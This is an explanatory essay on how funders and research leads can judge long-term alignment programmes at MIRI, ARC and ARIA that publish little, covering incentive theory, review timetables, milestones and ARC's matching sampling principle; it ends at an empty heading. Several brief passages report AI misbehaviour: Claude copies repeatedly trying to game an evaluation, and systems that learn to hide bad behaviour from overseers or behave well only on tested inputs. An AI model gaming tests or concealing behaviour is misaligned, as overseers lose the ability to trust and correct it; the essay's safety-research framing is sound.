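# Judging progress in sheltered AI alignment programmes that produce no publications or benchmark results

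## What a sheltered alignment programme is and why it is hard to judge

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Engineers build a modern system by training a large network of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will try to do in an unfamiliar situation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants powerful models to be helpful and honest instead of trying to manipulate and deceive people. Its founder, Paul Christiano, returned to lead it in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he explains why penalising bad behaviour in training may not achieve this. A system may learn to avoid the penalty without giving up the behaviour, and a capable enough system could do that by keeping people from noticing.

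In much alignment research, as in other branches of computer science, researchers train a model, test it, publish the result and compare scores. A sheltered programme, by contrast, is research that a funder pays for over several years and excuses from regular publications, benchmark results (scores on standard tests) and product deadlines. The funder can renew, cut or end the programme's money. The research lead works inside the programme, chooses its direction and answers for it. Eventually, one of them has to decide whether the work is making progress.

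### Why anyone would shelter alignment work

The most obvious reason is that the research can take a long time to yield visible results. ARC hopes to automate the search for explanations of how neural networks work, which nobody can do for today's large models. Its researchers give up on an algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story of how it eventually breaks down, so they can rule out most candidates early, on paper, without building them. A month of this work may be very productive and still produce only a list of ideas that do not work.

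The result may also be a concept rather than a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent two decades on the technical side of the problem, calls its aim deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI explained the word in November 2018 with the example of infinity. A child who learns that eight plus infinity is still infinity might subtract infinity from both sides and seem to prove that eight is zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way, and students today avoid the confusion because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. MIRI's own example of success was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote that he was excited because somebody could now write down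 such a theory, which nobody could do a few years earlier, and not because of any particular theorem in the paper.

Becoming a little less confused about something is an awkward result to show a funder. Soares complained that AI research has no venue for announcing this kind of progress, partly because a new insight tends to sound obvious once someone has stated it. An outsider can therefore easily confuse real progress with a truism.

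Publication can also be dangerous, because an insight into how to steer an AI system might help someone build a more powerful one. This worry was among MIRI's reasons for the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy it announced in 2018, under which results stay internal unless MIRI specifically decides to release them.

### Three organisations and some vocabulary

MIRI focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. MIRI (2025) told donors that it now works mostly on communications and governance and supports only a small amount of in-house alignment research.

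The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was founded in 2021 and has a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Its researchers look for formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks, meaning accounts of a network's inner workings that can predict its behaviour without running it.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder. Ammann, who directs its Safeguarded AI programme, writes in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA's programmes pursue capabilities that are unlikely to arrive without its intervention. According to ARIA's web page for *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding and builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce software and control systems with mathematical guarantees of correctness.

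None of the three fits the definition of a sheltered programme exactly. ARC posts research on its website, ARIA publishes its theses and funding calls, and MIRI kept releasing some work after 2018. But each made a long-term bet whose value could not be judged by counting papers, and insiders at each wrote down how they thought the bet was going.

Funders and research leads have several tools for tracking a sheltered programme. They also need terms for two ways it can go wrong while everyone stays busy.

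| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Internal milestone | A dated, written statement of something the programme should know or be able to do, which someone checks without publication |
| Progress forecast | A prediction, recorded in advance, of how much progress a line of work will make in a set period |
| Intermediate write-up | A document that states what the programme now understands, before there is a finished result; the programme need not release it |
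| Advisory review | An assessment by people outside the programme who have access to its work |
| Kill criterion | A condition, written down in advance, that ends the work or forces an explicit decision about ending it |
| Stagnation | Work continues on the original problem, but understanding of it no longer improves |
| Drift | The problem under study changes without anyone deciding that it should |

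### Two ways to be wrong

Someone judging a sheltered programme can mistakenly end one that would have succeeded or keep funding one that will fail. Trying harder to avoid the first mistake usually makes the second more likely.

In an invented example, a funder has twenty programmes, of which four would succeed if left alone and sixteen would fail. After three years the funder looks for signs of progress. Half of the good programmes show a strong sign, and a quarter of the failing ones show something that passes for it. If the funder closes every programme without a strong sign, it loses two good programmes and keeps four failing ones. If it also accepts weaker signs, which three quarters of the good programmes and half of the failing ones can show, it loses only one good programme but keeps eight failing ones. Saving one good programme therefore means funding four more failing ones. Changing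 the threshold only trades one mistake for the other. To make fewer of both, the funder needs a better test, one that failing programmes are less likely to pass.

The chance of success needed to justify continuing a programme depends on how valuable success would be. If success has value *V*, the remaining work costs *c* and the chance of success is *p*, then continuing makes sense when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. When success would be worth fifty times the remaining cost, any chance above 2% is enough. Christiano reasons similarly about ARC. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete, and considers that an exceptional opportunity because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A funder should not rely too heavily on this figure, since it is a director's estimate of his own organisation in a post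 that also advertises jobs there, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Even when a funder is right to keep supporting long-shot programmes, most of them will fail.

This makes the judge's task harder, since the judge has to tell a one-in-ten chance from no chance at all, and in most years the two look much the same. But Christiano thinks that because ARC is now pursuing a specific and falsifiable technical bet, there is a significant probability that, if the bet fails, its researchers will find out within six to twelve months. A programme whose failure would stay hidden for five years is a much worse risk at the same odds, because waiting wastes little time only when failure can be seen quickly.

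Funding a dead programme is also a more visible mistake than ending a programme too early. The money spent appears in the accounts (MIRI's expenses for all its activities were between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024). Ending a programme too early leaves almost no evidence of the mistake, because nobody finds out what the programme would have discovered. A funder who learns only from known mistakes will therefore probably become too strict.

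A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was bad. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) says that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking in a personal capacity called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. Employees have an obvious reason to think so, but the view is coherent. Outside events can also remove the point of work that was going well enough. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts that ARIA called off a funding competition in 2025 because AI had advanced faster than the agency expected.

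### What silence tells a funder

MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy left its donors with almost no output to judge. The best-known statement of this problem comes from a donor writing as Larks, who compared AI safety organisations' output with their budgets each year. Larks granted that secrecy might be right. If some research is both hazardous and necessary, someone has to do it in private, and MIRI was a plausible candidate. But MIRI would have been equally silent if its researchers had found nothing worth publishing, had fooled themselves into believing they held exciting secrets, were slacking, or were doing something bad and did not want to be caught. Paying on trust invites charlatans, but refusing to pay gives researchers a financial reason to reveal things that may be dangerous.

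A year without published results is little help in judging a sheltered programme. Suppose a funder puts the odds that a programme is on course at one to four. Silence should lower those odds only if a failing programme is more likely to stay silent than one that is on course. That is true of ordinary laboratories, because one that was on course would normally have published something. But the funder of a sheltered programme has agreed to the silence in advance, so the programme will almost certainly publish nothing whether it is failing or on course, and the odds stay at one to four.

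When MIRI announced the policy, it listed as one drawback that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting, and it expected to feel the full effect of this.

Larks considered several ways donors might come to trust secret research. They could rely on researchers of impeccable character whose moral code they understood, but Larks did not think that MIRI, or many other organisations, met that standard. Large donors could become insiders, read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller donors, but Larks had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement. Employees might also leak any wrongdoing while keeping the dangerous ideas secret, though this was more a hope than a plan. Larks had given to MIRI for many years but did not give in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure, and also because MIRI had a large budget and reserves.

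Financial reserves make patient research possible, but they also remove one of the few outside checks on a programme. MIRI told donors in 2025 that it aims to hold at least two years' worth of reserves so that it can start projects with long time horizons. Larks argued that a charity with a lot of money in the bank can go astray more easily, because it does not have to convince donors of its value.

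Publishing everything would not have solved the donor's problem either. In an earlier review, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, Larks called MIRI's published work "hard to independently judge" because it was technical, abstract and rarely useful outside MIRI's own long-term plan. A donor also cannot safely judge the hidden part of a programme by the visible part. In 2020 MIRI warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

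### Goodhart's law

These difficulties may make a funder want to drop the shelter and ask for a steady number of papers. A count of papers is a proxy, something easy to observe that people use in place of the progress they care about. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research practice, quotes the usual wording, which Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

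A funder might tell a team to produce two papers a year. The team has two problems it could work on. One might take five years and could either settle an important question or produce nothing. The other can be divided into six-month pieces. The team picks the second, which it can do without any dishonesty. After three years the funder has six papers, but they show only that the team can write two papers a year.

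*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) mentions selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour as mechanisms through which the law works. All of them could affect this team. A funder who renews only the most productive teams will select those whose problems happened to be small. A quota changes the number of papers directly, but not whatever used to produce both papers and understanding. And a team under pressure may game the count, for instance by splitting one result into several publications.

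Academic researchers have often gamed publication measures. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) collects examples from earlier research, including thinly sliced publications, ghost authorship and faked peer reviews. It also analysed more than 120 million papers and put annual output at about 174,000 in 1950 and over 7 million in 2014. That growth does not by itself show that publication counts have become a worse measure, since a larger scientific workforce would also write more.

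Funders still ask for publication counts. An institution that must account for its spending prefers indicators that outsiders can read and that it can defend if challenged, as *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review* notes from the literature on audit. It is easier to tell a board "we renewed them because they published eight papers" than "we renewed them because they seem less confused". AI may be making counts an even worse measure of sheltered programmes, which exist to pursue risky new topics. The same paper cites 2026 work by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI raises the productivity of individual scientists while their collective output clusters around established topics and away from risky new ones.

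Counting internal results instead of publications still pushes a team towards easier problems. A team that owes its funder two internal results a quarter will choose problems that yield two a quarter, with no outside readers who might have noticed. Yet a funder who checks nothing faces the same choice Larks faced in 2018, between trusting the programme and refusing to fund it. The funder needs to identify checkable evidence that a programme making no progress would struggle to produce, but that one making progress could produce without choosing easier problems.

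## Agreeing the goal, the length of shelter and the review dates

A funder can look for such evidence only if both sides agreed at the start what the programme was trying to find out. After three years without publications, the funder and the research lead may remember the original aim differently, and each will have a reason to prefer their own version. Before work starts, they should write down the problem, the steps by which solving it would make AI safer, the assumptions that would make the programme fail if they were false, who may read the work, and which reviews can affect funding.

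### What to put in writing

The *Heilmeier Catechism* is a good place to start. It is a set of eight questions that DARPA, the US defence agency for high-risk research, uses to assess every proposed programme. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote them.

| Question, in short | Fit with theoretical work |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Good, though a plain answer takes effort |
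| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Poor if nobody can do it at all |
| What is new in your approach, and why might it succeed? | Good |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Good; the answer is the chain of steps from a result to safer AI |
| What are the risks? | Good, if the answer names the assumptions behind the plan |
| How much will it cost? | Good for a year's work, poor for a finished result |
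| How long will it take? | Poor |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Poor |

To answer the questions about time and exams, a research lead would already have to know how the research will proceed. A lead who could name the theorem due in month 18 would have done most of the thinking already. If the funder insists on an exam, the lead will sensibly pick one the team can pass, which creates the same problem as paper quotas. The funder can answer the question about time better than the lead can, by stating how long it will pay before it needs a reason to continue. Internal milestones can partly replace the exams.

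Some programmes have no current practice to improve on, as was the case with MIRI's logical induction. The lead can then answer the question about current practice by listing earlier attempts and explaining where each one failed.

The problem needs wording that an outsider could check later. If a team proposes to "improve our understanding of how goals arise in neural networks", almost anything it does over the next five years will fit that description. A better version would be: "Nobody can examine a trained network and estimate how often it will deceive its users in untested situations. We want a method that makes this estimate from the network's internals and is more accurate than extrapolating from tests." An outsider can then ask whether the method exists and, if it doesn't, what the team has learned about why.

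ARIA states the goal of its Safeguarded AI programme at two levels. In plain terms, AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can check it, and the programme aims to close that gap. In technical terms, its theory teams aim to develop a common language for modelling systems, including those whose possible states are neither finite nor discrete. When the programme finishes at the end of 2027, an independent mathematician could check whether such a language exists.

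Precise wording has a drawback in conceptual research, where the main result may be a better way to state the problem. A team that comes to understand the problem better may decide that its original question made no sense, and under strict terms this would look like a broken promise. The terms can let the lead amend the statement, as long as the old wording stays on file with a dated explanation of the change. In the second version of its thesis, from May 2026, ARIA explains what has changed and links to the 2024 original.

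Outsiders can often judge the steps from a result to safer AI more easily than the research itself. Suppose the team has a 20% chance of finding its method, the method then has a 50% chance of working on the largest models, and developers then have a 50% chance of using it. The chance of all three is 5%. If a change in the industry cuts the chance that developers use it to 10%, the total falls to 1%. If success is worth fifty times the remaining cost, the programme needs at least a 2% chance of success to justify its funding, so it is no longer worth the money even though nothing in the research went wrong.

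Two of Safeguarded AI's founding assumptions also stopped holding within about two years. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the programme's funding competition and moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools. ARIA had also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks it against mathematical safety guarantees. Timely international agreement on this began to look less likely, and the programme turned towards making society more resilient. Without a written thesis, ARIA could much more easily have carried on with the old plan, or changed it without anyone noticing.

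The list of assumptions should be short, perhaps three to five items, because a list of thirty will always contain something false. Each assumption needs a sign that would show it had failed and a named person to watch for it. The funder and the lead can decide separately, in the kill criteria, whether a failed assumption ends the programme.

DARPA's questions don't cover secrecy, so the terms must also state who may read everything, who may read only summaries, and which outsiders, if any, may read with the lead's permission. They should also say who keeps the unpublished work if the programme ends, or the funder may pay for years of research that is lost when the team disbands. Every extra reader might leak something dangerous, but a funder with too few readers has nobody to vouch for the work. Researchers also tend to write guardedly for someone who controls their salaries, so the funder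 can give full access to a reader who has no vote on renewal. The people who do vote must then rely on that reader's account.

### Why exploration needs patience

The length of shelter and the review dates affect which problems researchers choose. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out what a funder should pay for if it wants someone to try something new. In the model, the funder hires a researcher for two periods. In each period the researcher can slack off, use a known method or try an untried one, and the period ends in success or failure. The funder sees the outcomes but not which option the researcher chose.

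Write *p*₁ for the known method's chance of success and *p*₂ for the untried method's chance, which nobody knows. Manso assumes that

E[*p*₂] < *p*₁ < E[*p*₂ | one success].

The untried method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the known method. A researcher who explores uses the untried method in the first period, keeps it if it works and goes back to the known method if it fails. The benefit of exploring therefore comes mostly in the second period.

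Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned this model into a game about prospecting for gold. One mountain yields 100 nuggets half the time. A second mountain has a 35% chance of being rich, in which case it yields 100 nuggets every time, and otherwise it yields nothing. A player who stays on the first mountain for both periods can expect 50 nuggets in each, or 100 in total. A player who starts on the second mountain can expect only 35 in the first period. In the next period, that player has a 35% chance of collecting another 100 and a 65% chance of going back to the first mountain and expecting 50, which averages 67.5. The total is 102.5, so exploring is slightly better overall, although the player can expect to be 15 nuggets behind after the first period.

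Suppose the player keeps 10% of the gold and bears the cost of the effort, which is 0.25 nuggets per period on the first mountain and 0.75 on the second. Exploring earns the player an extra 0.25 nuggets on average but costs an extra 0.675 in effort, so the player stays with the known mountain. If the player instead keeps 10% of the gold from the second period only, exploring leaves the player 5.575 nuggets after costs, while the best alternative, staying at home in the first period and working the known mountain in the second, leaves 4.75. The player now explores, even though the funder has offered less gold. Under ordinary profit-sharing, the funder would have to give up 27% of the gold to get the player to explore.

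Ederer and Manso had 30 people play the game. When the second mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 9 of them started there if they earned a share of all the gold, and 24 did if they earned a share of only the later gold. On a fixed wage, 25 stayed at home. But when the second mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, rewarding only late gold gave the funder an expected profit of about 59 nuggets, given how people actually played, compared with 76 under ordinary profit-sharing. A funder should therefore judge whether an idea has a reasonable chance before sheltering it.

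Manso finds that, in general, the cheapest contract for getting a researcher to explore pays nothing for an early success. Such a payment would tempt the researcher to use the known method, which is more likely to succeed early. By waiting to pay, the funder also learns more about what the researcher did in the first period. Under this contract, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

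The funder should sometimes pay for an early failure, because it can be better evidence than repeated success that the researcher tried something new. In Manso's main numerical example, the known method succeeds 50% of the time, while the untried one succeeds 30% of the time at first and 70% after a success. An early failure is therefore 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the known one (0.7 against 0.5), while two successes in a row are only 0.84 times as likely (0.21 against 0.25). Researchers who slack off also fail, so the funder must combine any payment for early failure with a large reward for later success.

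A series of short contracts costs more to achieve the same result, and sometimes cannot achieve it. If each contract rewards success in its own period, the researcher may use the known method, and if it rewards failure, the researcher may slack off. The threat of dismissal discourages slacking but also pushes researchers towards whatever is least likely to fail soon. When the main risk is that the researcher will fall back on the known method, the funder does best to promise to keep the researcher on, even in some cases where it will later regret the promise. Manso also shows that if the funder can judge early results better than the researcher can, it must share that judgement, because the researcher needs it to decide whether to switch methods. The researcher should not lose money because of that judgement.

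Manso's model assumes that the funder can tell success from failure at the end of each period. A sheltered programme breaks this assumption, because in alignment theory the funder and researchers may disagree about that for years. Manso also considers a funder who gets some direct but imperfect information about what the researcher is doing. The best contract then bases pay partly on the work itself, and more so as the information improves. This is a good argument for reading rights, because a funder who cannot tell whether a proof strategy will succeed may still be able to tell from the team's notes whether they seriously attempted the hard problem.

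### Evidence from lemonade stands and biology grants

Ederer and Manso also tested the theory on a less tidy task. People in a laboratory at Harvard Business School ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price, recipe and colour. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so players who moved there usually did badly at first.

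The researchers randomly assigned 51 people to a fixed wage, 46 to half of all their profits, and 47 to a delayed reward of half their profits from the last ten periods only. By the final period, about 60% of the fixed-wage group were selling at the school, compared with 40% of the profit-sharing group and 80% of the delayed-reward group. The delayed-reward group also had the highest average profit per period, at 111 francs (the game's currency), compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the profit-sharing group. The fixed-wage players explored a fair amount but kept poorer records of what they had tried, which is a risk for a funder who promises money and never asks for anything.

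Two further groups had the delayed reward and a threat: their game would stop after ten periods if they had earned less than 800 francs, a sum they could reach without exploring. The 71 players who faced only the threat chose a new location 47% of the time in those ten periods, against 82% without the threat. The other 78 were also promised severance pay of 250 francs if their game stopped early, and they explored 59% of the time. Among players whose game continued past period ten, 45% of those who faced only the threat and 65% of those with severance pay finished at the school. But when Ederer and Manso counted all the players at period ten, including those whose game then stopped, severance pay made no statistically significant difference to finding the best location. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an early threat reduces exploration, but weaker evidence that severance pay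 offsets the harm.

The lemonade sellers saw their profits after every period and finished within about an hour. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked at whole research careers. It compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, with scientists on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. According to Slate, HHMI had chosen its biologists between 1993 and 1995.

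HHMI appoints investigators for five years and typically renews them at least once. Investigators regard the first review as lenient, and the data show that performance mattered much more at the second. Those who lose the appointment receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. The standard NIH grant, by contrast, lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project with defined deliverables, and is hard to renew after a failure. HHMI investigators can drop an idea that isn't working and move the money to another.

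HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them with average grant holders would have been useless. Azoulay and colleagues instead chose NIH-funded scientists from the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and kept those who resembled the HHMI investigators on the factors that matter for selection. They gave more weight to the scientists who looked most like HHMI appointees, then compared how each group's output changed over time. Comparing changes removes stable differences between the groups, such as one group having always published more.

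By this comparison, HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign of riskier research, but total output rose by about as much, so the share of papers that flopped can hardly have changed. The better evidence of exploration is that the investigators' topics changed more after appointment and a wider range of journals cited their work.

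These scientists were not randomly assigned to funders, so HHMI may have spotted promise that the statistics did not capture. Its support also brings money, prestige, strong colleagues and talented trainees. The study cannot show how much of the effect came from the five-year term, the lenient first review or the two-year exit, because every investigator received all three.

A bigger problem for the funder of a sheltered programme is that HHMI investigators publish a great deal, averaging 29 papers in their first five years. For renewal, each submitted their five best papers and defended them before a panel of eminent scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also relied on publications, measuring success by citations. Their results support long intervals between reviews and gentle exits, but provide no method for judging a team that has published nothing.

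### A five-year timetable

The timetable below is for an invented programme that costs £1 million a year. Like HHMI's, it has a mild first review and a two-year exit, but the first review comes after three years instead of five. Alignment funders can rarely wait as long as HHMI, because the assumptions behind a programme may fail within two years, as ARIA's did.

| Month | What happens | Effect on the money |
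|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both sides sign the terms | The funder commits £3 million for three years and £1.5 million for a possible exit |
| 6, 18, 30 | The team explains what it tried and what failed, and an outside reader responds | None |
| 12, 24 | Both sides check the list of assumptions | They may move money within the programme, but the funder may not reduce it |
| 36 | First full review: did the team make serious attempts at the stated problem, and what did it learn? | The funder renews or gives two years' notice |
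| 37 to 60, after notice | The team finishes, writes up its work and looks for other support | £1 million in year four, £0.5 million in year five |
| 37 to 60, after renewal | Work and the smaller meetings continue | £1 million a year |
| 60 | Second, stricter review: does the team understand the problem much better than at the start? | The funder renews again or starts a two-year exit |

The funder should keep the right to stop payments immediately for fraud or misuse of money. Otherwise, no meeting before month 36 may affect funding, because a research lead who suspects that the month 18 meeting is a secret test will prepare for it as a test. The funder can make this promise more believable by keeping the people who vote on renewal out of these meetings.

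Separating advice from money also protects the programme from bad advice. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. As Azoulay and colleagues recount, the reviewers liked two of them and strongly recommended that he drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, and later wrote that without good data in time his NIH funding would have ended abruptly. The work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. Many scientists who ignored such advice presumably failed, and their stories went untold, but a researcher should not have to risk the whole laboratory to disagree with a reviewer.

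If the team could have known by month 12 that its idea was hopeless, waiting until month 36 costs the funder £2 million for two more years of work on it. For a bet like ARC's, whose failure could become clear within a year, a first full review at month 18 would make more sense. But if a programme is still looking for the right concepts, a review at month 18 would mostly reward whichever team had chosen the easiest ones.

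The long exit also costs money. With three months' notice, the funder would spend £0.25 million after a negative decision, compared with £1.5 million under the timetable. A funder with ten such programmes that ends seven of them at month 36 would pay an extra £8.75 million, almost enough to take two more programmes through their first three years and an exit. Part of this pays for teams to write up what failed, which can save the next team from repeating it. The rest is what the funder pays so that researchers don't spend year three looking for safer problems or other jobs. The laboratory result on severance pay was uncertain, so a funder short of money might reasonably cut the exit to one year before it cuts the three years of protected work.

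The promise also has to be credible. A funder's priorities or staff may change by year three, and researchers who expect this will behave as if they had a short contract. Paying the whole £4.5 million at the start would remove the doubt, but it would leave the programme with a large reserve and little need to convince anyone, which was the danger Larks saw in MIRI's savings. A programme that has two years of reserves and receives a two-year paid exit worth 18 months of full funding could carry on unchanged for three and a half years after its main funder lost confidence in it. The funder can place the money with a third party that releases it each year unless the terms allow a stop, and can agree at the start that large reserves shorten the paid exit.

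## Setting internal milestones when the result cannot be specified

The first full review comes after three years, so the team needs something definite to discuss at the smaller meetings in months 6, 18 and 30. The research lead cannot promise results by those dates, but can promise to pursue a particular question until a set date and write down beforehand what would count as an answer.

### Fixing the question and leaving the answer open

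A usable milestone includes a question, a date, the evidence that would settle the question either way, and the person who will check it. The invented programme in the last section was meant to estimate, from a network's internals, how often the network would deceive its users. Its lead might write: "By month 18 we will have a method that works for networks with one layer of learned weights, or an example of such a network on which every method of this type must fail." The funder would learn something from either outcome, and the lead doesn't have to predict which it will be.

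Leads will often want a third option, a report on why the question proved too hard. Any team can list difficulties, so the terms should require the team to identify the step at which its best attempt fails, in enough detail for the checker to try to repair it.

Five kinds of milestone suit this sort of research. The examples all belong to the same invented programme.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
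| A special case solved | Estimate the rate of deception in networks with one layer of learned weights |
| A counterexample found or removed | Build a network that fools the current method, or repair the method so that a known example no longer fools it |
| A vague question made precise | Define "deceive" so that two outsiders, working separately, agree on 45 of 50 new cases |
| An assumption tested | Find out whether the internal signals that the method reads survive another month of training |
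| A stated baseline beaten | Halve the error of an estimate based on 10,000 test conversations, at the same computing cost |

Each kind of milestone has its own weakness. A special case is worth solving only if it contains a difficulty that the solved cases lack. Otherwise a team can spend years on minor variations on its first success. A counterexample matters more when it rules out a whole family of methods than when it exposes one careless definition. A team can make a vague word precise by defining it as whatever is easiest to measure, so the checker should supply some cases with obvious right answers to test the definition against. The team should first test the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false, even if another is easier to test.

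Baselines are the most tempting kind of milestone because they produce a number. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested how well a small AI model could teach a larger one to judge chat responses. A score of 0 meant the larger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant the larger model reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude model, working as independent researchers, reached 0.97 in five more days. But when Anthropic applied the best method to one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The copies of Claude had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

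Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a stricter test in a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents use public benchmarks to develop training methods against ten problems such as deception and flattery. They then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not worked on, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours, so the human baseline is fairly weak. A funder can cheaply copy the extra tests by withholding some cases from the team.

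### ARC before its milestone

ARC worked for years without a standard of this kind. It wanted formal "heuristic" explanations of neural networks: arguments that fall short of proof but let an algorithm estimate what a network will do. In a typical heuristic argument, one assumes that two events are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

An example with three fair coins shows how this works. One test passes if coins 1 and 2 both land heads, and another passes if coins 2 and 3 both land heads. Each test passes a quarter of the time, so someone who presumes the tests are independent will estimate that both pass one time in sixteen. Both actually pass when all three coins land heads, which happens one time in eight. The estimate is too low because the tests share coin 2, and an algorithm that receives this explanation can correct its estimate.

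ARC hoped to do the same for networks with billions of weights. But it had not decided how accurate an estimate had to be, or how much computing it could use, so nobody could say when a method was good enough.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a sequence of posts about ARC's overall vision and several obstacles to it, and ARC pointed its readers to the posts. Someone in his position can be a valuable critic for a funder, because he knows the work and no longer depends on it for a salary. But his posts predate most of the technical work that ARC now considers central, so they are a better guide to the older agenda than to the present one.

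The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace its author had seen since first interning there in 2022. The author attributes most of this to the more specific goal of estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling does. This is one insider's impression, in a post that also advertises jobs, and ARC had not yet published the results behind it. But the post names the problems ARC believed it had solved, so an outsider can check the claim against them.

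The goal comes from a simple scheme for making an AI model safer. A developer builds a detector that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, and trains the model until a catastrophe is unlikely even on those inputs. The search and the training both require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Running the model on random inputs and counting catastrophes is hopeless when they are very rare.

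ARC gives an example in which the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance that all of them hold is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this only by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. A developer who understood that the conditions were independent could estimate each one's probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results, using about 3 × 10⁶ inputs in total. At a million inputs a second, the first method would take about 32,000 years and the second about three seconds.

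The saving depends on the understanding being correct. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC compares an estimate to what random sampling would achieve with the same amount of computation. If a network's output has variance *V*, the average of *N* random runs has an expected squared error of *V*/*N*. ARC writes ε² for 1/*N*, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

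The matching sampling principle is a conjecture about a network *M* with weights θ. The network takes two inputs, a context *c* and a further input *x*, both strings of random bits, and it outputs a number. The conjecture is that for every network design *M* there is an estimator *G* such that, for every choice of weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, for which the following three conditions hold at every ε > 0:

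1. *G* runs in time O(Time(*M*_θ)/ε²), which is roughly the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take.
2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

ARC gave a good example of removing a counterexample when it attacked its own definition. The first version had no context *c*, so the explanation could simply include the correct average, and the estimator could copy it out without any understanding of the network. ARC noticed this loophole and added the context. The estimator now has to answer a question drawn at random, and the explanation cannot depend on which question comes up.

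The third condition has no formal definition. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, explains the usual rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator returns about 0.0001, because it averages the hundred outputs it has checked with a guess of 0 for all the others. It can return 1 only if the explanation shows why the network always outputs 1.

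This is because ARC is worried about AI systems that behave well on every input their developers think of testing. The sampler is probably right in this case, but the same assumption is dangerous when applied to such a system.

ARC aims only to match sampling because it does not expect to beat it on every network. Some of a network's behaviour may be due to chance, with no shorter explanation, and then an estimator can do little better than check cases one by one. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

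ARC also has a second version of the principle, because an explanation that nobody can find has no practical use. In this version, a second program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, using about as much computing as the training itself. If that worked, it would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense compared with avoiding a catastrophe.

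### What ARC has solved since

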